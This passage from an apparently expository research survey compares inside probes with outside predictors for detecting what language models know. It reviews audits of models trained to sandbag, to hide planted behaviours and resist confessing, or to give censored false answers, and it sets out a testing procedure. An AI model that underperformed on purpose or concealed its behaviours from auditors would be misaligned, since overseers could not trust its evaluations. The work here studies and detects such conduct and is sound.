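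In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single worked solution to a test question and checked whether their scores rose. This method requires permission to change the weights but does not read internal states. Cedar improved so much that the team correctly identified it. The team ran out of time to try the method on the one test where Oak underperformed. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points. The team finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

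A gain after training does not prove that a model was concealing an ability, because Baobab also gained 10 points on a science test. The size of the gain does not show how much a model was concealing, either. Oak's password restored only 13 points, so a gain of 35 includes improvement unrelated to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training may be more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. With so few models and one blue team, they could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

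### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator instead of a human team, so they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, using four combinations of training methods. This produced 56 models, all of which had some training not to confess.

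The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in every condition and had one extra tool in most. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each target and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three outside tools that change how the target continues a text made almost no difference when the investigator wrote the inputs itself (34.5% to 35.0%). When a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the same tools, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

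Tools that read or change internal states helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when the models had learned from example conversations instead. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool, which pushes the target's internal states towards honesty, did harm overall because the target then often confessed to faults it did not have.

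For one planted behaviour, how much internal access appears to help depends on the baseline. Some targets learned to express scepticism about particular laws to regulate AI. In one set of 16 runs, the investigator identified this behaviour once with chat alone, eight times with a tool that lists active features, and 14 times with a tool that describes internal states in words. These are large gains over chat alone, but two of the outside tools with automatically written inputs each succeeded 15 times.

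The investigator had the same token limit in every condition, but the tools' output did not count toward it, so neither did the second model's work. The researchers also spent considerable effort filtering the output of the inside tools. The success rates therefore reflect each complete tool, including the help it gives the investigator, rather than inside or outside access alone.

A low success rate can also mean that the investigator used a tool badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. For models trained to cheat on programming tests, a tool correctly pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. An evaluator who wants to know whether the internal states contain information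 has to test that separately from whether an investigator can use it.

*Pando* (2026) controls some of these differences. Its models follow planted decision rules that the researchers know exactly, and auditors have a fixed number of queries. It scores tools that use a model's internals by how much better they predict new behaviour than methods without internal access. It also varies whether training taught the model to explain its rule truthfully, falsely or not at all. Without this variation, a tool might seem to recover the rule from internal states when asking the model would have revealed it.

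### An audit of released models

Auditors of released models have no planted answer to check against. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found a partial substitute in Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about topics like the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers claim that the models know the facts and that their internal states represent whether a censored statement is true.

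The researchers wrote 90 test questions, collected more than 1,500 reference facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and checked those facts with another model. The strongest evidence that the models know the facts came from their behaviour. When the researchers asked the smaller of two Qwen3 models each question ten times, its combined answers supplied 26% of the facts. After they fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, its answers supplied 73%. The extra facts must have been in the model already, because the fine-tuning data did not contain them.

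To test whether internal states reveal false answers, the researchers trained probes on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same reply, but one followed an instruction to answer truthfully and the other an instruction to answer falsely. The probes therefore could not learn from the wording of the replies, although they could learn to detect the instruction. They still distinguished true answers from false ones on the censored questions, which contained no such instruction.

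In the audit, GPT-4.1 mini judged each answer from the transcript alone. The censored model did the same when the researchers presented the answer as another model's work, and it was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini. The probe was less accurate than the censored model's own judgements for the larger Qwen3 model and about as accurate for the smaller one, but it took less computation because it did not need to write a long assessment.

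The outside reader, GPT-4.1 mini, had supplied the reference facts that determined the correct labels, so Casademunt and colleagues treat its accuracy as an upper bound. The researchers trained the probes only on unrelated examples, although they used other evaluation data to choose the probes' layers and training instructions. Training a probe and a text classifier on the same labelled censored answers would be a fairer test of what the internal states add.

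The results also depended on how the researchers asked for a judgement. When they asked the smaller model whether its own last answer contained errors, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Yet it could judge the same answer fairly well when the answer appeared to come from someone else. An evaluator who relied on the model's reports about its own answers would have greatly underestimated the knowledge it could display.

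### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

These experiments differ in how the target acquired its knowledge and in why it does not show it.

| Models | How the model acquired the knowledge | Why it does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-word models | Fine-tuning by the researchers | The same fine-tuning |
| Quirky models | Ordinary training, plus fine-tuning on correct answers for Alice | Fine-tuning on errors for Bob |
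| Cedar and Oak | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning by the red team |
| Censored Qwen3 models | Ordinary training | Training by the developer |
| Models in *Inside-Out* | Ordinary training | Nobody trained the model to conceal it |

The main worry is that planting a secret leaves traces that a natural one would not. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier draft of their work, where they trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret. The inside methods were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. After the researchers added at least ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, those methods largely stopped working on direct questions about the word. The researchers suggest that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model, which would make them harder to read.

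Artificial training could also put inside methods at a disadvantage. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. Such a model is probably just giving a learned response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Taylor and colleagues have the same concern about Cedar and Oak, which may not represent themselves as underperforming. A model that planned to deceive its evaluators might have clearer signs of deception in its internal states, so probes could work better on it.

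*AI Deception* (2025) argues that studying models with planted deception helps researchers understand and detect deception that emerges unintentionally, even though the planted kind covers only a limited range of strategies chosen by people. Planted underperformance is also realistic in one case, when a malicious developer trains a model to fool evaluators. Nobody knows which kind of training will produce models most like future ones, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

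Researchers can check directly for some of the artificial traces that planting a secret leaves in a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests whether a classifier can tell a trained model's written reasoning from the original model's. If the training has left no visible trace, the classifier should be right only 50% of the time. A second test checks whether words related to the secret appear in the difference between the two models' internal states. If a model passes both tests, an inside method's success on it is less likely to be due to how the researchers planted the secret.

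Results on planted secrets carry over only partly to the censored models. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation worked very well on two of the three kinds of secret-keeping model, but it made the censored models' answers less honest than usual. Having the model complete plain text, the best method in *AuditBench*, was also among the best on the censored models. It also worked on much larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

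Even the censored models are an imperfect example of natural concealment, because their developers trained them to censor. The behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected from ordinary conversations are closer to what an auditor of a released model might find by chance, and the inside tools did not help with them. The team is unsure whether the gains other researchers measured on planted behaviours would carry over to natural ones.

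## How outside predictors improve with size, data and resemblance

Most of the comparisons so far tested one outside predictor at one strength. When the target or a probe on its states did better, a stronger outside predictor might have done as well. An evaluator can strengthen the predictor by training it on more of the target's behaviour, using a larger model, giving it more information about each case, or choosing a model that resembles the target. Researchers have measured the effects of data, information and resemblance, though only on a few tasks. The benefit of size is closer to an assumption, because the larger predictors they tested usually differed from the smaller ones in other ways.

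### More examples of the target's behaviour

In the main experiment by Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B much less accurately than Llama 70B predicted itself. To check whether GPT-4o had seen too few examples, the researchers varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000. Its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, well below Llama 70B's 48.5%. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at about 36.2% with 20,000 examples, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

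The 35.2% figure differs from the main comparison, where GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B with 31.8% accuracy. Binder and colleagues report both figures alongside the same 48.5% for Llama 70B and do not explain the difference. It may come from separate training runs or a different mix of test questions. The higher figure is the safer baseline because the target should have to beat the best recorded outside predictor. Using it cuts Llama 70B's lead from 16.7 to 13.3 points, which still supports the conclusion. Small changes along the curve mean little, though, because two measurements of what looks like the same quantity differ by 3.4 points.

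The curve also covers only one way of adding data, because all the training examples came from the same six datasets. The test questions came from six others. Another thousand lists of countries may do little to help GPT-4o predict how Llama 70B continues a story, whereas a seventh dataset might have helped. Dataset coverage does seem to matter for GPT-3.5, the weakest target. On new prompts from the training datasets, it lost its small advantage, and more capable models predicted it better than it predicted itself. The other three models kept their advantage on those prompts.

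The training method also stayed fixed. The researchers made one pass through the data and reused a learning rate from earlier work without tuning it. They plotted self-prediction only at 30,000 examples. A matching curve for self-prediction would help test the suggestion by Karvonen and colleagues that a model's advantage in predicting itself appears only after enough training.

An outsider can also learn from the behaviour of other models. Much of the research on this concerns *assessors*, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines as external models that predict a system's performance on individual tasks from features of those tasks. Some assessors predict the performance of only one system, but *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes a generic assessor that learns from the results of many models. It represents each model by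 its successes and failures on a small set of reference questions, so researchers only have to run a new model on those questions to make predictions about it.

On questions like the ones in its training, the generic assessor did about as well as assessors built for a single model, which need many more of that model's results. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that a predictor trained on eight models outperformed predictors trained on one. The number of examples from the target model is therefore a poor measure of how much information an outside predictor has. Both results concern whether answers are correct, and models have a lot in common in that respect. Other models' records would presumably help less in predicting the second character of Llama 70B's next word.

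### Larger models and more flexible probes

Ashuach and colleagues tested a larger outside predictor by also probing the states of Qwen-3-32B, which has about four times as many parameters as their main target models. The larger model made little difference. Gemma kept its small lead on the full factual datasets. On the disagreement subsets, only two factual gaps lost statistical significance, both on Mintaka, the smallest of the three datasets.

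They also found, with Qwen-3-32B as the target, that an outside predictor can be much smaller than the model it predicts. On all three full factual datasets, a probe on the states of a model with at most nine billion parameters predicted the larger model's successes slightly better than a probe on the larger model's own states, by 0.006 to 0.014. On the disagreement subsets, the probe on the larger model's own states did better by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but not on Mintaka.

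The disagreement subsets are a poor test of whether size helps an outsider. On these subsets, signs of an outsider's own success mislead its probe, and those signs may be clearer in a larger model's states. A larger outsider could therefore do worse on the subsets while doing better on ordinary questions. The full datasets do not have this problem, but the published gaps compare the target with the best outsider in each case, so they do not isolate the effect of the extra parameters.

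Ashuach and colleagues also tested probes with more capacity, replacing the linear ones with small neural networks with one hidden layer. The gap was again significant in all nine factual comparisons on the disagreement subsets, and there was no significant gap in mathematics. On the full datasets, Gemma's states gave the best predictions in seven of nine factual cases with linear probes and in all nine with neural networks. The factual gap is therefore not a side effect of using linear probes. A network with one hidden layer is still a modest predictor, though, and the researchers acknowledge that both kinds of probe may miss some of the information in the states.

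In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compared many more outside predictors, all fairly simple. They used the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with over 11,000 questions, to train predictors of whether a given model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's text. They turned the text into numbers with four methods, which ranged from counts of short word sequences to a large commercial model from OpenAI. They then trained three classifiers on the output of each method, which makes 492 pairs of a language model and a predictor.

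Most of these pairs performed close to chance, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. No way of representing the text was consistently better than the others, so the more sophisticated OpenAI model helped little here. *100 instances is all you need*, however, reported that OpenAI's representations outperformed simpler ones on questions like those in training. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these performed worse than the simpler classifiers. The assessors did even worse on a different benchmark.

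An AUC near 0.7 is of limited practical use. If a user lets a model answer only the questions on which the assessor expects success, and wants at most 10% of the answers to be wrong, far fewer questions qualify than at a 20% tolerance. Pacchiardi and colleagues found this even for the best models. But most of these outside predictors were weak, so beating one of them would show little about what outside predictors can do. The benchmark's rules allow assessors that read the target's internal states, so it could be used to compare inside and outside predictors fairly, although the published baselines are all outside predictors.

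People are also a weak baseline. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than random guessing at predicting GPT-4's successes. They also cite research in which people overestimated how well models would perform, particularly larger models in high-stakes situations.

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) summarises two other findings about size that appear to conflict. Kadavath and colleagues are reported to have found that larger models predict outcomes more accurately, and another group that small models can predict the performance of larger ones on some tasks. In the first, models predicted their own success, so the predictor and the target grew together. A larger model may be a better judge, or its successes may be easier to predict. Neither finding shows how accuracy changes when only the outside predictor grows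 and the target stays the same.

Measuring the effect of size directly would require training several sizes of one model family on identical examples from one target. None of the studies above did this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to later work the scaling laws for assessors, which are formulas that relate an assessor's accuracy to its size. Parameter count alone would not determine how well a predictor does. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was a better judge of every model than Qwen2.5-7B, although the two are nearly the same size.

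### More information about each case

An outside predictor can improve without changes to its size or training if the evaluator gives it more information. Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar measured this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using 12 model configurations from six developers, including some models tested both with and without reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules as a customer-service agent.

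Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour in each of a set of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. A predictor estimates the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. To score well on sycophancy, it must give higher estimates for subjects in which the model abandons correct answers more often, and it scores zero if it gives every subject the same estimate.

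The table shows the average correlations for several predictors.

| Information given | Target, about itself | Target, about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves, averaged) |
| The target's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves, averaged) |
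| Other models' measured rates in the same conditions | – | – | 0.53 |

The targets' predictions improved with information, but outsiders used the same information at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4, given a target's identity and record, predicted that target better than the target predicted itself from the same record. Its lead could reflect greater skill, since several targets are small and the two sides did not swap roles. That explanation matters less because the targets did no better at predicting themselves from their own records than at predicting another model from that model's record.

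The models' predictions were no less accurate when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". When the models saw the exact questions, the general wording did better by 0.03, which could easily be chance. Each model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with an average correlation of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models describe how AI assistants usually behave. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. When the models worked from a description of harmful behaviours, their estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

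The most accurate predictor averaged the measured rates of the other models and used no data from the target. Someone who has tested a dozen assistants therefore already knows a good deal about the next one. This baseline takes the most work for a new behaviour, because someone has to run all the other models first. The researchers treat it as a measure of what models have in common, not as a standard that self-prediction has to meet.

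None of the 15 methods gave an outsider both the exact questions and the target's record, so the rows of the table do not form a single scale of increasing information. The best outsider who could study the target might therefore score above 0.35. Models also differed little by size. On four of the evaluations, the most capable models averaged 0.36 when they predicted themselves from the exact questions, compared with 0.32 for the smaller ones. The most capable models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

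Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour but also changed it, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every predictor against the fine-tuned version of the target.

### How high a correlation could go

A correlation of 0.24 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest correlation possible. The sycophancy evaluation used only 20 questions per subject, so the measured rates depend a good deal on luck. Even a predictor that knew the true rates would not match the measured ones perfectly. The *noise ceiling* is the expected correlation for such a predictor.

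Suppose the target's true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects. With 20 questions per subject, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The true differences then make up 66% of the variance in the measured rates, a share that statisticians call the *reliability*. The ceiling is its square root:

noise ceiling = √reliability = √0.66 ≈ 0.81

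The square root appears because only one side of the comparison is noisy. If the researchers measured every rate twice, the two sets of results would correlate at 0.66. The ideal predictor's estimates contain no noise, so they correlate with either set at 0.81, the square root of 0.66. With 100 questions per subject, the ceiling would rise to about 0.95. A real predictor that scored 0.40 would have reached about half of the 0.81 ceiling and 42% of the 0.95 ceiling.

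Blandfort and Pawar estimated reliability by simulating repeated measurements from the observed rates. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation where reliability was below 0.5 or the model never showed the behaviour. The simulation treats the observed rates as the true rates, but chance makes observed rates vary more than true ones, so the ceilings are probably a little too high. They estimated that the typical model reached 27% of the ceiling when it predicted itself from the exact questions, while the average of other models' measured rates reached 69%.

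The ceiling also helps to separate a model that lacks self-knowledge from a task with nothing private to know. If other models' average rates correlate with the target's as strongly as the noise allows, they already account for all the measurable differences between conditions. The researchers estimate what is left over:

share specific to the target = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / noise ceiling)²

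With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, this share would be 44%. Actual estimates range from about 4% for knowledge of academic subjects, where the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 97% for the airline agent. A model is therefore almost certain not to beat outside predictors on academic subjects, while self-knowledge could give it a large advantage on the airline task.

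On that task, the models' predictions of how often they would break the rules scored 0.15 with their own records, ahead of −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.09 for the other models' average behaviour. Each score rests on only seven conditions per model, so the lead may well be luck. This kind of task is still worth testing for privileged access with more data.

Across all the evaluations, the models' predictions from the exact questions added information beyond the other models' average behaviour. The correlation that remained after controlling for that average was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This analysis resembles the conditional method of Hewitt and colleagues, which measures what a source adds to a baseline. The extra signal need not be private, however, because a careful reader of the questions might notice the same things, and the average of other models' behaviour does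 not include such a reader.

### Models that resemble the target

The strongest outsider may be a model that closely resembles the target. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this idea to test 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. (The same three researchers worked with Harvey Lederman on the study of temperature reports.)

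They measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities the model gives a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs from it in one feature. The indirect method asks the model which sentence is better and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. If a model can consult its own preferences, its answers should track its own sentence probabilities more closely than they track another model's. To test this, the researchers correlated every model's answers with every model's sentence probabilities.

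They also ranked the pairs by resemblance. The closest pairs were versions of OLMo-2 that its developers had trained from different random starting weights. The next closest were pairs of the same model before and after its training to follow instructions, followed by other members of the same family and then unrelated models. As a separate measure, they correlated the two models' sentence probabilities.

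Models with similar sentence probabilities predicted each other better. But a model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than those of its close relatives, and only about 0.03 better than those of unrelated models. After Song, Mahowald and Hu allowed for similarity, the fit to a model's own probabilities was slightly worse than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. They conclude that the answers contain information about language but show no privileged access.

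A target may predict itself better than an outsider does because the two models differ. Binder and colleagues swapped the roles of Llama 70B and GPT-4o, which cancelled out any difference in general skill, but in both directions the outsider still had different training data and habits from the target. Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that these differences could explain the target's advantage without any introspection. An outsider that shared the target's design and training data would remove most of that explanation. If the target still predicted itself better, the remaining advantage would have to come from something as particular as its own weights.

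A near-copy of the target is the most demanding baseline, but it can also hide real self-access. Suppose a target can work out its own answers perfectly, and a near-copy gives the same answer on 95% of prompts. If the near-copy works out its own answer and gives that as its prediction, it is right 95% of the time, so the target leads by only five points despite perfect self-access. The target would lead by 50 points against an unrelated model that used the same method and agreed with it on half the prompts.

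The same arithmetic limits what the grammar experiment can show. No model's answers correlated with its own sentence probabilities at more than 0.25. Suppose a model reached 0.25 entirely by using those probabilities, and a near-copy's probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.95. The model's answers should then correlate with the near-copy's probabilities at about 0.24. A difference of 0.01 is too small to detect reliably with so few pairs. The comparisons with less similar models are therefore better evidence for the negative conclusion. Song, Mahowald and Hu also did not train the models to report their preferences, and acknowledge that another setting or a larger model might give a positive result.

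A near-copy of the target still counts as an outside predictor if it uses its own internal states and never reads the target's. The only exception is an exact copy, because its states on a given text are identical to the target's, and reading them amounts to reading the target's. Researchers differ on which near-copies to include. Song, Mahowald and Hu deliberately included versions that differ only in their random start. Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's behaviour from that of other models, but left out versions that shared its weights and differed only in whether they reasoned first.

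A developer usually has earlier versions of a released model to use as outside predictors and can fine-tune new ones cheaply, but a version from a new random start requires repeating the entire original training. An outside auditor of a closed model may be unable to obtain any of these. A target model can have no advantage over its siblings, as when Li, Guo and colleagues found that close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B explained its features about as well as it did. The target can still have an advantage over anything the auditor can build, and only that comparison matters for the auditor.

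### What a levelling curve establishes

When an outside predictor's accuracy stops rising as training data is added, more data of the same kind will not help much. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, tripling the data from 10,000 to 30,000 examples brought no meaningful gain, so a shortage of such examples is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap. Measurement noise is also unlikely to explain it, because the target model picked its most likely token every time, which made its answers almost perfectly repeatable and put the noise ceiling close to 100%.

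The curve does not show why GPT-4o stopped improving. It may have lacked information that only Llama 70B's states contain, examples from the right datasets, a training method suited to the task, or enough similarity to Llama 70B. Training a near-copy of Llama 70B on the same examples would help separate these possibilities. If the near-copy levelled off at 48%, the 13-point gap would reflect how different GPT-4o is from Llama 70B. If it levelled off near 35% despite giving the same answers as Llama 70B to most prompts, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

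A curve that looks flat may be rising slowly. A gain of half a point for every doubling of the data would add less than one point between 10,000 and 30,000 examples, much less than the unexplained difference between 31.8% and 35.2%. Such a slow rise would matter for a claim that no outsider could ever match the target, but much less for a claim about feasible outsiders, because the gap would stay wide at any budget an evaluator is likely to have. The existing curve supports this narrower kind of claim about GPT-4o, fine-tuned in one pass on up to 30,000 examples from six datasets.

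## How to test a claim of hidden knowledge

A levelling curve supports a claim about one outsider trained in one way. For a broader claim, an evaluator has to compare the target with several outsiders, under limits set before the results are in. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State what the predictors have to predict and how each case gets its label.
2. Set limits on what the outsider may see and spend.
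3. Build outside baselines, from the most common outcome up to a fine-tuned peer model and a combination of predictors.
4. Give inside and outside predictors the same labelled examples and the same amount of tuning.
5. Choose the best inside predictor and the best outside predictor on data that the final test does not use.
6. Compare the two on the same test cases.
7. Repeat the comparison with stronger outsiders.

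### The prediction and the budget

The task description should specify the target's version and sampling temperature, when the prediction is made, and how answers are marked. A poor marking rule can create a signal by itself. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logic problems and tried marking the answers by keyword overlap. A probe on the internal states then predicted "correctness" with an AUC of 0.856, but keyword overlap depends on wording, and a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the answer scored 0.870. When two stronger models marked the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors did well.

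The budget should cover the text and outputs the outsider may read, the number of labelled examples, the number of queries to the target, and the computing for both training and prediction. The evaluator also has to enforce it. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe failing to enforce a limit of 60 seconds per dataset when they compared their program, which searches automatically for a good predictive model, with two established programs. Their program checked the time only between attempts, so it used a median of 120 seconds, while the other two used 70 and 62. It also chose its best model using the test data. On the 143 datasets they later re-ran, their program had originally won 59.4% of the time. After they corrected both faults, it won 34.3%, and its lead over each of the others was no longer statistically significant. They attribute most of the drop to unequal computing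 time.

### From the commonest outcome to a combination

Each baseline tests a different explanation for the inside predictor's success, so a strong one does not make the simpler ones unnecessary.

| Outside baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The most common outcome, every time | The outcomes are lopsided |
| A few visible features, such as length and topic | The probe detects an obvious shortcut |
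| A text classifier trained on the same labels | The probe detects a shortcut nobody suspected |
| A probe on a peer model's internal states | Any model that reads the text represents the useful information |
| A peer model fine-tuned on the target's record | The target's tendencies are learnable from its behaviour |
| A combination of these | Different outsiders each hold part of the answer |

Simple baselines sometimes outperform more sophisticated methods. In the logic experiment, a classifier that used four signs of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted the model's success before it answered better than any probe on its internal states did. On the separate task of checking a given conclusion, a measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion had an AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.642 for a general-purpose text encoder. An evaluator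 who had tried only the encoder would have set the baseline too low.

A probe on an untrained copy of the target is another useful control. The copy has the same design but random weights, so it holds nothing the target learned. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) used this control on models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For half of the models, the untrained copy classified sleep stages and emotions at least as well as the trained one.

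Combining outside predictors helps when they make different mistakes. If three predictors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Real predictors share many errors, so the gain is usually smaller. The evaluator should fit the combination on training data and then treat it as one more candidate baseline.

### Equal labels and equal tuning

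Both sides of a comparison should train on the same labelled cases. Several comparisons in earlier sections gave one side more help. The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from labelled answers, while the scores based on output probabilities did not. In the belief experiment, the classifiers had 450 examples and the models had 30.

Researchers should also put as much effort into choosing settings for the outside predictor as for the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which compares ways of probing internal states, chooses settings by the same rule for every method. With more than 128 examples, for instance, it trains on 80% of them with each setting and keeps the setting that does best on the other 20%.

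For a fair comparison, equal effort means trying the same number of settings for each model, even if the models end up with different ones. Jeon and colleagues found that using a single learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, left the untrained copies under-trained and made the benefit of earlier training look too large. A peer model may likewise need a different learning rate from the target.

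### Choosing the best of each without looking at the test

A model has dozens of layers, and an evaluator may try a probe on each. Every measured score is partly luck, so the highest score tends to belong to a layer that was lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The gap is the inside score minus the outside score, so the direction of the error depends on where the selection takes place:

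- Choosing the best *layer* by its test score makes the inside score too high and *overstates* the gap.
- Choosing the best *outsider* by its test score makes the outside score too high and *understates* the gap.

The two errors rarely cancel, because there are usually more layers than outside predictors. On a test of 2,000 questions, an accuracy of about 77% has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 0.9 points. If chance errors were unrelated, the best of 12 equally good layers would look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of three equally good outside predictors would look about 0.8 points better. The measured gap between the two would then be about 0.7 points too large.

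The actual bias is often smaller, because all the candidates face the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. Zhang and Zhao recorded the test score of every model their program tried and found that selection added at most 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of the amount calculated by assuming unrelated errors.

For layers, Jeon and colleagues measured the bias directly:

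selection penalty = (highest test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on separate data)

In their brain-recording models, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty seems smaller for language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes 12 layers per model and reports average penalties of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In the logic experiment, choosing the layer properly changed the result by no more than 0.001, since the same layer came out best in all 30 rounds for the smallest model. But a penalty of 0.019 would matter for gaps like the ones Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions, which averaged about 0.02.

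With plenty of data, the remedy is to keep separate sets of questions for training, for choosing the layer and settings, and for testing. With little data, evaluators can use nested cross-validation, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes as one cross-validation inside another. The outer loop sets aside one part of the data for testing, and the inner loop divides the rest again to choose the layer and settings. This repeats until every part has been used for testing.

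An evaluator can also choose the layer by a rule fixed in advance. Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose probe achieved, on separate data, at least 95% of the best layer's gain over guessing. If the best layer had an AUC of 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. Ashuach and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging over layers, but their premium gap uses the best outside model. If they identified that model from the test results, the gap is slightly understated. This error is acceptable when an evaluator claims a gap, because it works against the claim, but not when the evaluator denies one.

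Selective reporting has the same effect as selecting layers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case that applies here. Suppose the true gap is −1 point, meaning the outsider is better, with a standard error of 1 point. If evaluators report only positive results, the average reported gap will be about +0.5 points, which is about 1.5 points too high.

### An invented example

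The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to predict, before a target model answers, whether it will get a trivia question right. The test has 2,000 questions, and the target answers 1,200 correctly, so always predicting "right" scores 60.0%. The inside predictor is a probe on the target's internal states. The outside predictors are three models from one family, fine-tuned on the same labelled questions used to train the probe.

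| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common outcome | 60.0% |
| Outsider with 1 billion parameters | 68.0% |
| Outsider with 8 billion parameters | 72.0% |
| Outsider with 64 billion parameters | 74.5% |
| Inside predictor | 78.0% |

The inside predictor and the largest outsider are both right on 1,410 questions and both wrong on 360. Only the inside predictor is right on 150, and only the outsider is right on 80. The gap comes entirely from those last 230 questions:

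gap = (150 − 80) / 2,000 = 0.035, or 3.5 points

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each question. That difference is +1 on 150 questions, −1 on 80 and 0 on the rest:

standard error = √[(150 + 80)/2,000 − 0.035²] / √2,000 ≈ 0.0075

95% interval = 3.5 ± 1.96 × 0.75 ≈ 2.0 to 5.0 points

If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate tests, the interval would have been 0.9 to 6.1 points. Pairing narrows the interval because both predictors tend to succeed on the same questions, which removes much of the chance variation due to which questions were sampled.

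Related questions widen the interval. If the 2,000 questions covered only 500 facts, each asked in four wordings, and the difference between the predictors was the same for all four wordings of a fact, the test would have only 500 independent cases. The interval would be twice as wide, about 0.5 to 6.5 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

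The interval also doesn't account for random variation between training runs, so the evaluator should train each predictor several times. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, two measurements of what appeared to be the same outside predictor differed by 3.4 points.

The interval also does not apply to questions from another source. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes that detect unsafe prompts with classifiers that see only the text. On the dataset used to train them, the probes led by an average of 0.149 to 0.203 in AUC, depending on the model. On prompts that other people had written in a different way, the leads ranged from 0.029 to 0.200. Testing on a second dataset is therefore more useful than narrowing the interval on the first.

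### Trying larger outsiders

In the example, each eightfold increase in size improves the outsider, first by 4.0 points and then by 2.5. The second gain is 0.625 times the first. If every further gain is 0.625 times the one before, the gains form a geometric series, and the outsider's accuracy approaches a limit:

limit = 74.5 + 2.5 × 0.625 / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 78.7%

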